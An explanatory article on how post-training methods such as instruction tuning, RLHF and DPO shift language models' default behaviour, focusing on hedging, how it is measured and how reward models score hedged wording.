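# How RLHF and instruction tuning change a language model's default behaviour: hedging, caution and the preference for inaction

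## How a text predictor becomes a chatbot, and how the two are compared

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini began as models of this kind, and their makers then trained them further to answer users instead of continuing their text. When a question doesn't dictate the answer, this further training also shapes whether a chatbot commits to a view or hedges, whether it takes a side, and whether it advises a person to act or to leave things alone. Some of these habits may come from the further training, and some may already be present in the text the model first trained on. To tell the two apart, researchers ask a model the same questions before and after the further training and compare the answers.

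### From continuing text to answering questions

Pretraining comes first. Developers collect an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, with textbooks, academic papers and computer code mixed in. They adjust the network so that each token (a word or a fragment of one) becomes as probable as possible given the tokens before it. In symbols, pretraining minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

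The result is a base model. Its training objective doesn't refer to users, questions or truth, and this shows in the output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the large base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, then to John McCain and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Llama 3.1, responded to the same words with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

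Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and a model that has been through it is called a tuned model, usually released as the "instruct" or "chat" version. The first stage is normally instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It keeps the next-token objective but changes the data. Each example now pairs an instruction with a good reply, and only the reply's tokens count towards the loss. The pair is formatted with a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Because these markers rarely appear in ordinary text and are always followed by a good reply in the training examples, they become a strong cue for the assistant's way of writing. This cue makes it harder for researchers to compare the pretrained and tuned models fairly.

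Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example replies, so the model learns the habits of whoever wrote them as well as the content. People wrote most of the roughly 10,000 examples used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. Tülu 3 used about a million, and according to Lambert, most of them came from other language models, including GPT-4o. If those models hedged, Tülu 3's training examples would have included hedged replies.

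### The reward model and the penalty for drifting

Comparing two replies is easier than writing a perfect one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. The instruction-tuned model produces two replies to a prompt, a rater picks the better one, and developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such picks. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, ties that number to the raters' choices:

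$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the reply raters preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Only differences between rewards are meaningful. A gap of 0 corresponds to raters choosing each reply 50% of the time, a gap of 1 to their choosing the higher-reward reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 to about 88%.

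Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards replies that score well. Left to itself this would go wrong, since the reward model is a rough stand-in for human judgement and is trustworthy only near the kind of text it was fitted to. So *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, added a penalty for every token on which the model departs from its instruction-tuned starting point. The objective is

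$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the replies that $\pi$ produces, and it measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a smaller value lets the model move further from $\pi_0$ to increase its reward.

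This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix a prompt and require the probabilities to sum to one. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each reply's probability must vanish:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

where the constant $\lambda$ enforces the sum. The reward of a reply, less the price of having made it more likely, is therefore the same for every reply. Solving for $\pi$ gives

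$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

After RLHF, a response's probability is its probability under the starting model, $\pi_0$, times an exponential of the reward. This starting model is normally the instruction-tuned model, which already differs from the raw text predictor.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target by a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution round to express the reward through the model itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two replies to one prompt are compared, that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning:

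$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each training step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on the pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The newest common training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks whether a mathematics answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result replaces the reward model's score. Tülu 3's training included a short RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. RLVR was central to the training of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model of 2025. No program can check whether a person ought to report a friend to the police, so any effect RLVR has on a model's judgement about such questions is a side effect.

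A developer's recipe is the full set of data, methods and choices it uses to train a model. Recipes have become much more complicated than the three steps of 2022. For several recent models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, developers first trained a set of specialist models (more than ten for DeepSeek V4, nine for Kimi K3) and then taught a single final model to match them. When someone reports that "RLHF" made a model cautious, the evidence is usually about the whole recipe rather than RLHF alone.

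### How a small taste becomes a strong default

Suppose the starting model answers a question with a hedged reply 20% of the time and a direct one 80% of the time. Raters slightly prefer the hedged reply, enough for a reward gap of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The exponential factor is $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.4$. The odds of a hedged reply go from 1:4 to about 7.4:4, and its share rises from 20% to about 65%. The hedged reply is now the more common one, even though raters chose the direct reply more than a quarter of the time.

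The arithmetic is easier to see in odds. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption the reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so

$$\text{tuned odds} = \text{starting odds} \times (\text{raters' odds})^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model is evenly split and $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's replies split in the same proportion as the raters' preferences. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates that split. The table gives the share of hedged replies after tuning, when 20% were hedged before.

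| How often raters prefer the hedged reply | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 73% (reward gap of 1) | 40% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 69% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If 60% of raters prefer the hedged answer and 40% don't, the preference is so mild that nobody would think to write it into a guideline. Yet if the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak enough, training on that preference produces a model that hedges about 95% of the time. The consistency of a preference matters more than its strength. A slight preference that most raters share affects every training batch, but if raters disagree at random, the reward gap shrinks towards zero and the model's behaviour changes little.

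The starting point also matters. If the model had hedged only 1% of the time, the same reward gap and the same $\beta$ would have raised that to about 7%. Tuning under this objective multiplies the base model's existing tendencies, so two base models can end up with different defaults after identical preference training. This makes it hard to attribute a default to tuning or pretraining alone. Instruction tuning, which works by imitation, has no penalty for moving away from the base model and can introduce phrasings that the base model almost never produced.

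Real training differs from this calculation because it stops short of the optimum, hedged replies do not all earn the same reward, and the learned reward only approximates the raters' preferences. The formula shows the direction of effects and how steeply they can grow, but it can't be relied on to predict a particular model's percentages.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), found that annotators tend to favour replies that base models already rate as likely, even when choosing between equally correct replies. If the reward includes this preference as a term $\alpha \log \pi_0$, the solution becomes $\pi \propto \pi_0^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, a 70–30 split in the starting model turns into roughly 84–16. The same reply remains the most likely but gains probability, an effect known as sharpening.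 More data does not prevent this, because a perfectly fitted reward model would include the same preference.

### Who supplies the "human" feedback

Much of the feedback now comes from language models instead of humans. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while one from a leading model costs under a cent. Anthropic started the practice at scale with Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares two replies using a written principle, such as whether an answer encourages violence, and its choices become the preference data. Judge models now also score replies against checklists written for each prompt, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer. Companies still use human data and guard theirs as a commercial advantage.

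The make-up of the training data is public for Ai2's OLMo 3. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its DPO stage used 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the "preferred" reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the "rejected" one. No person or model judged these replies. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected replies from the output of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report, explains that a pair's usefulness depends more on the difference in quality between its two replies than on the quality of either one. That may be sound for teaching skills, but it also means that any way the large model differs from the small one counts as preferred, including how readily it qualifies a statement.

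A chatbot's default behaviour can reflect the biases of a judge model rather than human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that stand in for human preference and found them biased towards five features (length, heavy structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery) and poorly matched to what people preferred. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but a good deal of bias. By the odds formula, with $\beta$ at 0.5, a judge model that picked the vaguer reply 95 times in 100 would raise the share of vague replies from 20% to 99%.

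### Putting one question to two models

A model's behavioural profile is the set of tendencies it shows when the prompt leaves the response open. For example, "My sister wants to lend her savings to a friend; should I say something?" has many acceptable answers, and the ones the model gives most often are part of its profile, whereas a problem like "What is 17 times 23?" tests ability because it has one right answer. Researchers measure the profile with judgement tasks, usually dilemmas, bets or opinion questions with a short list of options. They give the same task to two checkpoints, which are the saved weights of one model at two points in its training, typically after pretraining and after the last stage of tuning.

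There are two ways to get an answer out. The first is to read probabilities. The researcher ends the prompt just before the answer would come and looks at how much probability the model gives to each option as the next token. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 base–tuned pairs and more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining and other games. Their prompts ended in an unfinished line of structured data with a slot for the decision. They read off the probability of, say, "accept" and "reject" and divided by the sum:

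$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{p(\text{accept})}{p(\text{accept}) + p(\text{reject})}.$$

This takes one pass through the network, involves no chance, and works the same way on both checkpoints.

The division hides how much probability the options received in total. If "accept" gets 60% and "reject" 20%, the result is 0.75, but it is also 0.75 if they get 0.6% and 0.2%, when the model would almost always write something else. So researchers discard cases in which the options receive little probability. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair of models from a game whenever either model put less than 80% on the decision words on average. When they rephrased the prompts in natural language or simplified the layout, the base models put so little probability on the decision words that those versions were unusable. Base models need a prompt whose form nearly determines what comes next, and the findings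 hold for prompts of that kind.

Discarding scenarios shrinks the sample and can bias the comparison. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gave 397 short scenarios to OLMo 3 and its base model as plain text, and set the threshold at half the probability on valid answers. The base model met the threshold on 359 scenarios and the tuned model on 242, which left 225 where both did. Those 225 are not a random sample, because they include only scenarios where both models followed the format.

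This method also limits the study of caution, because the division discards the probability of any reply outside the listed options, such as declining to choose or saying that it depends. The method can therefore show which option a model leans towards when it must choose, but not whether it would otherwise have chosen at all.

The second way is to let the model write a reply and then identify which option it chose. This is closer to what users see, and it leaves room for refusals and for "it depends". It requires a parser, which is a program or judge model that assigns each reply to an option. Reblitz-Richardson used a fixed series of rules that left refusals and undecided replies unassigned. On 200 real replies, these rules agreed with two judge models at least 99% of the time. The tuned model answered each scenario 32 times with some randomness, and the order of the options changed every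 time because models often favour the first option or a particular letter. This approach works poorly on base models, because much of what they write doesn't answer the question.

The two readings can disagree on the same model. Reblitz-Richardson made GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, choose a letter immediately, without reasoning, and compared that choice with the answer the model wrote freely. The two matched about 69% of the time, or 77% in a check that held the amount of reasoning equal. Both figures were below the 80% threshold set in advance. A next-token reading captures a model's initial answer, but many current chatbots reason at length before they answer.

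### When the comparison misleads

The most obvious problem in comparing a base model with a chatbot is that the base model's output may not be an attempt to answer. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) uses textbooks as an example. A good textbook deliberately includes wrong answers and then explains the mistakes. A base model that has learned this pattern may continue a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because...", and a script that reads only the first letter will record C as its answer. The model may also turn its "answer" into part of a new quiz question. Both continuations fit the prompt, even if the prompt says to answer correctly.

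Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models two kinds of argument to complete. An example of the valid kind is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore..." In the invalid kind, the second premise is "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. A model that merely picks the name not yet repeated and copies the words that came after it will produce a valid conclusion in the first case and a fallacy in the second. Across 7,600 prompts of each kind, most of the models completed both that way. Chan and colleagues conclude that neither the valid conclusions nor the fallacies are evidence about reasoning. They did not test tuned models on these prompts, so the experiment does not show that tuning stops this copying.

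Chan and colleagues also respond to two objections. The first is that developers now mix instruction data into pretraining, which blurs the line between base and tuned models. They grant this, but reply that pretraining text still contains unfiltered faulty answers, while post-training data is selected for success. The second is that a few worked examples in the prompt can get a base model to do a task. They accept that such methods can help, but the model may copy the examples' layout or how often each answer appears instead of doing the task.

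Their criticism is aimed at research on reasoning, where answers can be right or wrong. Part of it doesn't apply to judgement tasks, because a tendency is a fact about a model's output, whatever produced it. The rest is still a serious problem. If a base model splits evenly between acting and not acting while its tuned version strongly favours one option, tuning may have created that preference, or the base model may never have responded to the dilemma at all and tuning made it answer. A recent base model that has already trained on chatbot-style replies creates the opposite problem, because it will look more like its tuned version and the comparison will understate what tuning does.

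Prompt format is the other major source of error in these comparisons. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the tuned model's chat template can reverse a result. Removing it seems natural because a base model has no template, and both models then get the same plain text. Each scenario in the study offers someone a gain for breaking a rule. In one, a hospital administrator can secure a bonus by entering the average emergency-room wait as 29 minutes instead of 38. The model is given each scenario twice, once as the person who must act and once as an onlooker who says which option is right. The study measures the probability the model gives to the rule-breaking option when acting, minus the probability it gives to that option when judging.

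With the incentive removed, so that nothing was at stake, the tuned OLMo 3 model appeared more cautious when acting than the base model only because it was tested without its chat template. In plain text, the base model scored +0.024 and the tuned model scored −0.038. Under its own chat template, the tuned model scored +0.055.

Those two readings of the tuned model come from different sets of scenarios, and the second set was picked partly on the model's own choices, which inflates the figure. A cleaner check measured the checkpoint just after instruction tuning both ways on 310 scenarios, and the reversal held, with −0.019 as plain text and +0.033 under the template. The reversal is not universal, though. Every tuned checkpoint of both Ai2 recipes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, showed a shift in the same direction, with Tülu 3's shifts between −0.015 and −0.024. The study detected no shift in Meta's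 own tuned version of Llama 3.1 (−0.002), which is built on the same base model as Tülu 3. Readers therefore cannot correct the error in an older plain-text comparison without knowing how the particular recipe responds.

No format is fair to both models. Giving both identical plain text tests the tuned model outside the setting it was trained for. Giving each its native format, as Shapira and colleagues do in their main comparison (they also swap the formats as a check), changes the prompt and the weights at the same time. Reblitz-Richardson treats the base model's score as a description only and makes firm comparisons only between checkpoints that share a template. This approach is sound, but those comparisons can start only after instruction tuning, and the largest change may happen before that point.

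### Which models the evidence comes from

These comparisons require a base checkpoint that outsiders can download, and the leading laboratories rarely release one. The base models behind Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini are not public. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS-20B, but only for the tuned version, so Reblitz-Richardson's results have "no public base" in place of a base reading. Most evidence therefore comes from open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, often at seven or eight billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading commercial model.

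For the best-documented model families, researchers can compare models after each stage of training, not just before and after tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers published the training data and a checkpoint after each stage. OLMo 3 is especially useful because two full lines of tuning start from the same base model, one aimed at reasoning and one at conversation, and a third applies reinforcement learning to that base without instruction tuning.

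Comparing a tuned model with the wrong base model would count a difference in pretraining as an effect of tuning, but the right base can be hard to identify. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled 21 public checkpoints, three for each of seven lineages. InternLM2 had two candidate base models, one of which had undergone extra pretraining and was not the parent of the tuned version. The listed parent of SmolLM2's instruction-tuned release was a long-context variant, and the study had to use the published base instead.

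## Hedging: what it is and whether tuning adds it

Hedging is wording that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim or recommendation, such as saying "he might be late" instead of "he'll be late". Linguists call words like "might" weakeners and words like "certainly" strengtheners. A plain statement has neither, but people treat it much like a strengthened one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed people the opening words of a chatbot's answers to hard quiz questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. After a plain opening such as "The answer is", people relied on the chatbot nearly 90% of the time, about as often as after a strengthener. After a weakener, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

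People hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which a person can write out of politeness while being sure of it. People also hedge more with a manager or a teacher than with an equal, and a hedge protects the speaker's reputation if the claim turns out to be wrong. Pretraining text contains all these kinds of hedges, so a base model can produce hedges that are unrelated to how likely it is to be right.

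### Four kinds of hedge

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of scuffs on the floor. Can he do that, and what should I do?" The reply could hedge in any of these ways.

| Kind of hedge | What it weakens | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Marking uncertainty about a fact | A claim about the world | "Scuffs probably count as ordinary wear, so he most likely can't charge you." |
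| Softening a recommendation | A piece of advice | "You might want to consider sending him a letter." |
| Adding a disclaimer | The speaker's responsibility for the reply | "He can't charge you for ordinary wear. This isn't legal advice, so check with a lawyer." |
| Presenting both sides without choosing | The verdict the user asked for | "Some tenants dispute every charge and get their money back. Others decide that a small sum isn't worth a quarrel." |

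A reply can mix these kinds of hedging, and a disclaimer can follow a firm answer. However, a finding about one kind doesn't carry over to the others. Researchers can check answers hedged with "probably" against an answer key, but there is no key for how firmly a chatbot should recommend a letter. Presenting both sides also overlaps with declining to take a side, which has its own causes and its own literature.

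The definition covers only wording, so a hedge is still a hedge when it is accurate. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% and writes "it will probably rain", "probably" is the right word and also a hedge. Whether a speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right is a separate property, called calibration. This definition lets researchers count hedges without knowing the facts, but it also means that a rise in hedging after tuning could be an improvement.

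The opposite problem is a vague answer with no hedge word in it, such as "Deposit disputes involve the lease, the condition of the property, local rules and good communication." Everything in it is stated flatly, yet the tenant still doesn't know whether the landlord can keep the money. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used text like this in its experiments. A language model rewrote answers to touch on many aspects of the topic without detail, then produced a version of roughly the same length that covered one aspect in depth. The instruction for the vague version didn't ask for "might" or "perhaps". Vagueness of this sort avoids making a claim at all, whereas a hedge makes one weakly, so it is clearer to treat them as different faults.

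Conditional answers can look like hedges. Someone who says "He can charge you if you dragged furniture across the floor, and he can't if the scuffs came from walking" is fully committed to the answer in both cases. Hedge words can also have other uses, as in "you may keep the keys until Friday", where "may" gives permission.

### Counting hedges

The easiest way to count hedges is with a cue list, a set of words and phrases that a program searches for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, used 18 cues, including "perhaps", "might", "i think" and "not sure", and counted a reply as hedged if it contained any of them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a 12-entry list and stricter rules. Its program matched whole words, so "may" didn't match inside "maybe", and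 it ignored a cue if a negation such as "not" or "never" appeared in the three words before it.

The two lists can disagree completely. "You may want to write to him, and he'll likely give way" contains two cues from the 12-entry list and none from the 18-cue list. "I think you should write to him, and I believe he'll give way" contains two from the 18-cue list and none from the other. Each method also makes its own mistakes. A search for "might" that ignores word boundaries will find it in "mighty". A rule that ignores negated cues will skip "not likely", even though "rain is not likely" still expresses uncertainty. Both lists catch the first two sample replies in the table above and miss the disclaimer and the both-sides reply, so studies built on lists like these mostly measure uncertainty about facts, along with some softened advice.

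Zhou and colleagues built their list more carefully. They read models' replies, wrote search patterns for the markers they found, checked samples of 100 by hand, and repeated the process six times until the patterns were more than 90% accurate. The final list had 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners. But they fitted it to models from 2023 and warned that later researchers might have to adapt it.

A language model can count the hedges instead. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to extract the hedges from each reply and merge those with essentially the same form, which catches phrases that nobody thought to list. Instead of counting hedges, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had several models rate how confident a whole statement sounds, partly because cues interact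 within a statement and partly because readers differ. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%, a single score hides the disagreement. Yeh and colleagues therefore fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1, to the ratings of each statement. With parameters $a$ and $b$, the average perceived confidence is $a/(a+b)$, and a larger $a+b$ means the ratings agree more closely.

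None of these methods has an obvious right answer to test against. Zhang and colleagues compared their cue list with a model judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, on 10,000 replies from each of three sets of conversations. They reported the result as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 on conversations among models from four different families, 0.38 on conversations among four tuned versions of one Llama model, and 0.14 on conversations between two tuned versions of a Qwen model.

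If the list and the judge each marked 30% of replies as hedged, they would agree on 58% of replies by chance. A kappa of 0.70 would then mean they agreed on 87%, a kappa of 0.38 on 74%, and a kappa of 0.14 on 64%. Both methods are automatic, and Zhang and colleagues left a check against trained human readers to later work, so we can't tell from a low kappa which method was wrong. Their main result comes from the Llama conversations, where kappa was 0.38.

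### Four recipes on one base model

For that result, Zhang and colleagues used four tuned models built on Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's own Instruct version, two successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 (after its DPO stage and after its RLVR stage), and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of its R1 model. In each exchange, one model replied to a post from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and a second model replied after reading both the post and the first reply. With 16 pairings and 100,000 posts, this made 1.6 million exchanges. For their main measure, they checked for hedges only in the last paragraph of the second reply, because some models write out their reasoning before they answer.

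The table gives the share of second replies that contained at least one hedge. The last two rows show the overall rates for each responding model.

| First reply from | Meta Instruct responds | Tülu 3 (DPO) responds | Tülu 3 (RLVR) responds | R1-Distill responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 40% | 28% | 29% | 20% |
| Tülu 3 (DPO) | 34% | 21% | 21% | 16% |
| Tülu 3 (RLVR) | 35% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
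| R1-Distill | 40% | 20% | 22% | 34% |
| Overall, last paragraph | 37.6% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Overall, full reply | 40.2% | 32.4% | 28.9% | 93.3% |

The headline figure of 18.22 percentage points measures how much R1-Distill's hedging depends on its partner. R1-Distill hedged in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself and in 16% of its replies to a Tülu model. The difference between training recipes is about as large. When the partner was Meta's model, for example, another copy of Meta's model hedged in 40% of its replies and R1-Distill in 20%. The two Tülu checkpoints hedged at almost the same rate overall, so Tülu 3's short RLVR stage changed hedging little after DPO.

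In the full-reply row, the gap between the most and least hedged recipes grows from 15 points to 64, and R1-Distill moves from the least hedged to the most hedged. Its full replies contained about 6.8 hedges per 1,000 characters, compared with 0.5 or fewer for the other models. Almost all of that hedging happens while the model works towards a conclusion, so R1-Distill counts as a heavy hedger only if its reasoning counts as part of the reply. Replies were cut off at 300 tokens, so some of its last paragraphs may be unfinished reasoning.

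The study's title ranks recipe above model family (the line of models from one developer). The results support this ranking for second replies, where the largest hedging gap between comparable models from different families was 7.5 points. The ranking is less secure for first replies. Recipes within a family differed by up to 76.5 points on the full reply but only 19.5 on the last paragraph, while models from different families differed by up to 23.4.

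Errors in the cue list that affect every model equally would do little harm, because the study compares replies to the same posts, but a list that suits one recipe's vocabulary better than another's could create a gap by itself. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility and check it by removing the ten cues that differed most between families. The largest recipe gap fell from 10.4 to 6.5 points and the largest family gap from 7.5 to 4.6, so the ratio between them stayed at 1.4. However, the check covered a broader set of models, whose largest recipe gap was smaller than the 18-point contrast even before the cues were removed, so it bears only indirectly on that contrast.

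The Llama result held up better in a direct repeat. With every model instructed to act as a "thoughtful skeptic", R1-Distill's hedging still varied by 14.79 points depending on its partner. But reasoning training does not affect hedging the same way in every model family. The reasoning-distilled Qwen model hedged in 19% to 20% of replies regardless of its partner, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini hedged about 6 to 7 points less than GPT-4o.

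The experiment cannot show whether tuning adds hedging, because it tested four post-trained models but not the base model. If Llama 3.1's base version would have hedged in 30% of comparable replies, Meta's recipe increased hedging and the other three reduced it. If the figure was 15%, all four increased it.

### Base and tuned models compared directly

Zhou and colleagues did include base models, though old ones. They gave 284 multiple-choice questions to three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, an instruction-tuned model and one trained with RLHF. They also compared Llama 2's base and chat models. The base models and the instruction-tuned model used more weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), while the RLHF models used more strengtheners. This suggests that RLHF made models sound more certain and that instruction tuning alone did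 not.

Most of the prompts told the models to indicate how certain they were. When chatbots were given only the question, just 5% of answers carried any marker. The experiment therefore measured which markers a model chose when told to use some, and it gives little evidence of how often the model would hedge without being asked. It also covered only uncertainty about facts. Advice is harder to test this way, because a base model may not answer the tenant's question at all.

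With few direct comparisons to go on, researchers can also look at whether the reward that drives preference tuning favours or penalises hedged wording.

### What raters and reward models favour

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the shift in four public sets of preference data. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones, so raters mildly disliked doubt. They did not favour bold language either, since strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts. A reward model fitted to this data penalised weakeners much more heavily. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between a plain opening and a weakener means the plain one would be chosen more than 99% of the time. The test used fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer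 attached, which may have exaggerated the gap.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, along with the older one that Zhou and colleagues had used, on questions with known answers, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A sensible reward model would score a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer lowest. But when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with losses between 9.4 and 30.6 points. On school mathematics questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led a standard leaderboard, scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both versions were wrong, it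 scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. The one exception among wrong answers was a reward model from Ai2, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time on one set of questions.

The bias turned out to be easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct answers, and scaled the result to get a direction $p$ that represents hedged wording. They then removed that component from each new activation $h$:

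$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

After the change, the accuracy loss from hedging nearly vanished in every model, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The reward models now mostly scored the direct version higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher where they had ranked them wrongly. So they already held some information about their own reliability, which a blanket penalty on hedged wording had hidden. Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot against these rewards, and they tested only one rather clumsy phrase, so the effect on a finished model's use of words like "probably" is uncertain.

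Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference among models judging image descriptions, in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*. They changed the style of 96 replies from LLaVA 1.5 7B but kept their claims about the picture. For example, "There is a dog" became "there appears to be a dog". Three judge models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all gave the edited replies higher average scores, up 0.17 to 0.20 points from starting averages between 2.1 and 2.4. But the edits also added an opening phrase about "the visual information in the image" and a sentence of filler at the end, so the increase can't be attributed to hedging alone.

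Their other evidence isolates hedging better. They selected pairs of replies of similar length from a public preference dataset rated by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Part of that difference comes from replies with several hedges, since 60.6% of preferred replies had at least one, against 55.5% of rejected replies. When they instead chose the preferred replies using a score for how well the text matched the image, the ratio fell to 1.02.

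After DPO on judge-labelled pairs, LLaVA produced 2.3 times as many hedges across three tests. The share of replies with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55% on one test and from 77% to 100% on another. The total is a raw count, so longer replies would also raise it, and Liang and colleagues counted words such as "slightly" and "indicating" that don't always express doubt. Still, a mild preference for hedging in the data produced a much stronger one in the model, as the formula for preference tuning predicts. LLaVA had already been instruction-tuned, so the result shows that preference tuning can add hedging to a tuned model, but not how a tuned model compares with its base.

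A reward model can also learn to favour hedging as a side effect. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, wrote 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers and labelled the politer one as preferred. The politer answers contained 37% more hedges, but they were also 29% longer, and many had exclamation marks. After training on these pairs, a reward model's scores on separate advice questions followed the difference in hedges more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.07. This shows that a developer who rewards politeness may end up rewarding hedged wording too. It isn't evidence that real raters like hedges, because Puri and Prakash built the preference into the data.

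The reward model in that experiment was the same Skywork model that heavily penalised "I'm not entirely sure" in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Before the extra training, its scores for advice barely varied with the number of hedges. One answer in each advice pair was harmful, which could have hidden a small effect. Even so, a model that penalises admitting doubt about a quiz answer does not necessarily penalise advice like "you might want to see a doctor".

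The conflict with the image study is harder to explain, because "there appears to be a dog" also marks uncertainty about a fact. The difference may come from the task. In a quiz, the reward model can judge an answer right or wrong, so admitting doubt adds nothing. In a long image description, a judge looking for invented details has less reason to object to "there appears to be a dog" than to "there is a dog" if the dog is invented. The wording may also matter, because "appears to be" weakens a claim without drawing attention to the speaker's ignorance. Nobody has separated these explanations by giving the same judges both tasks and both kinds of wording.

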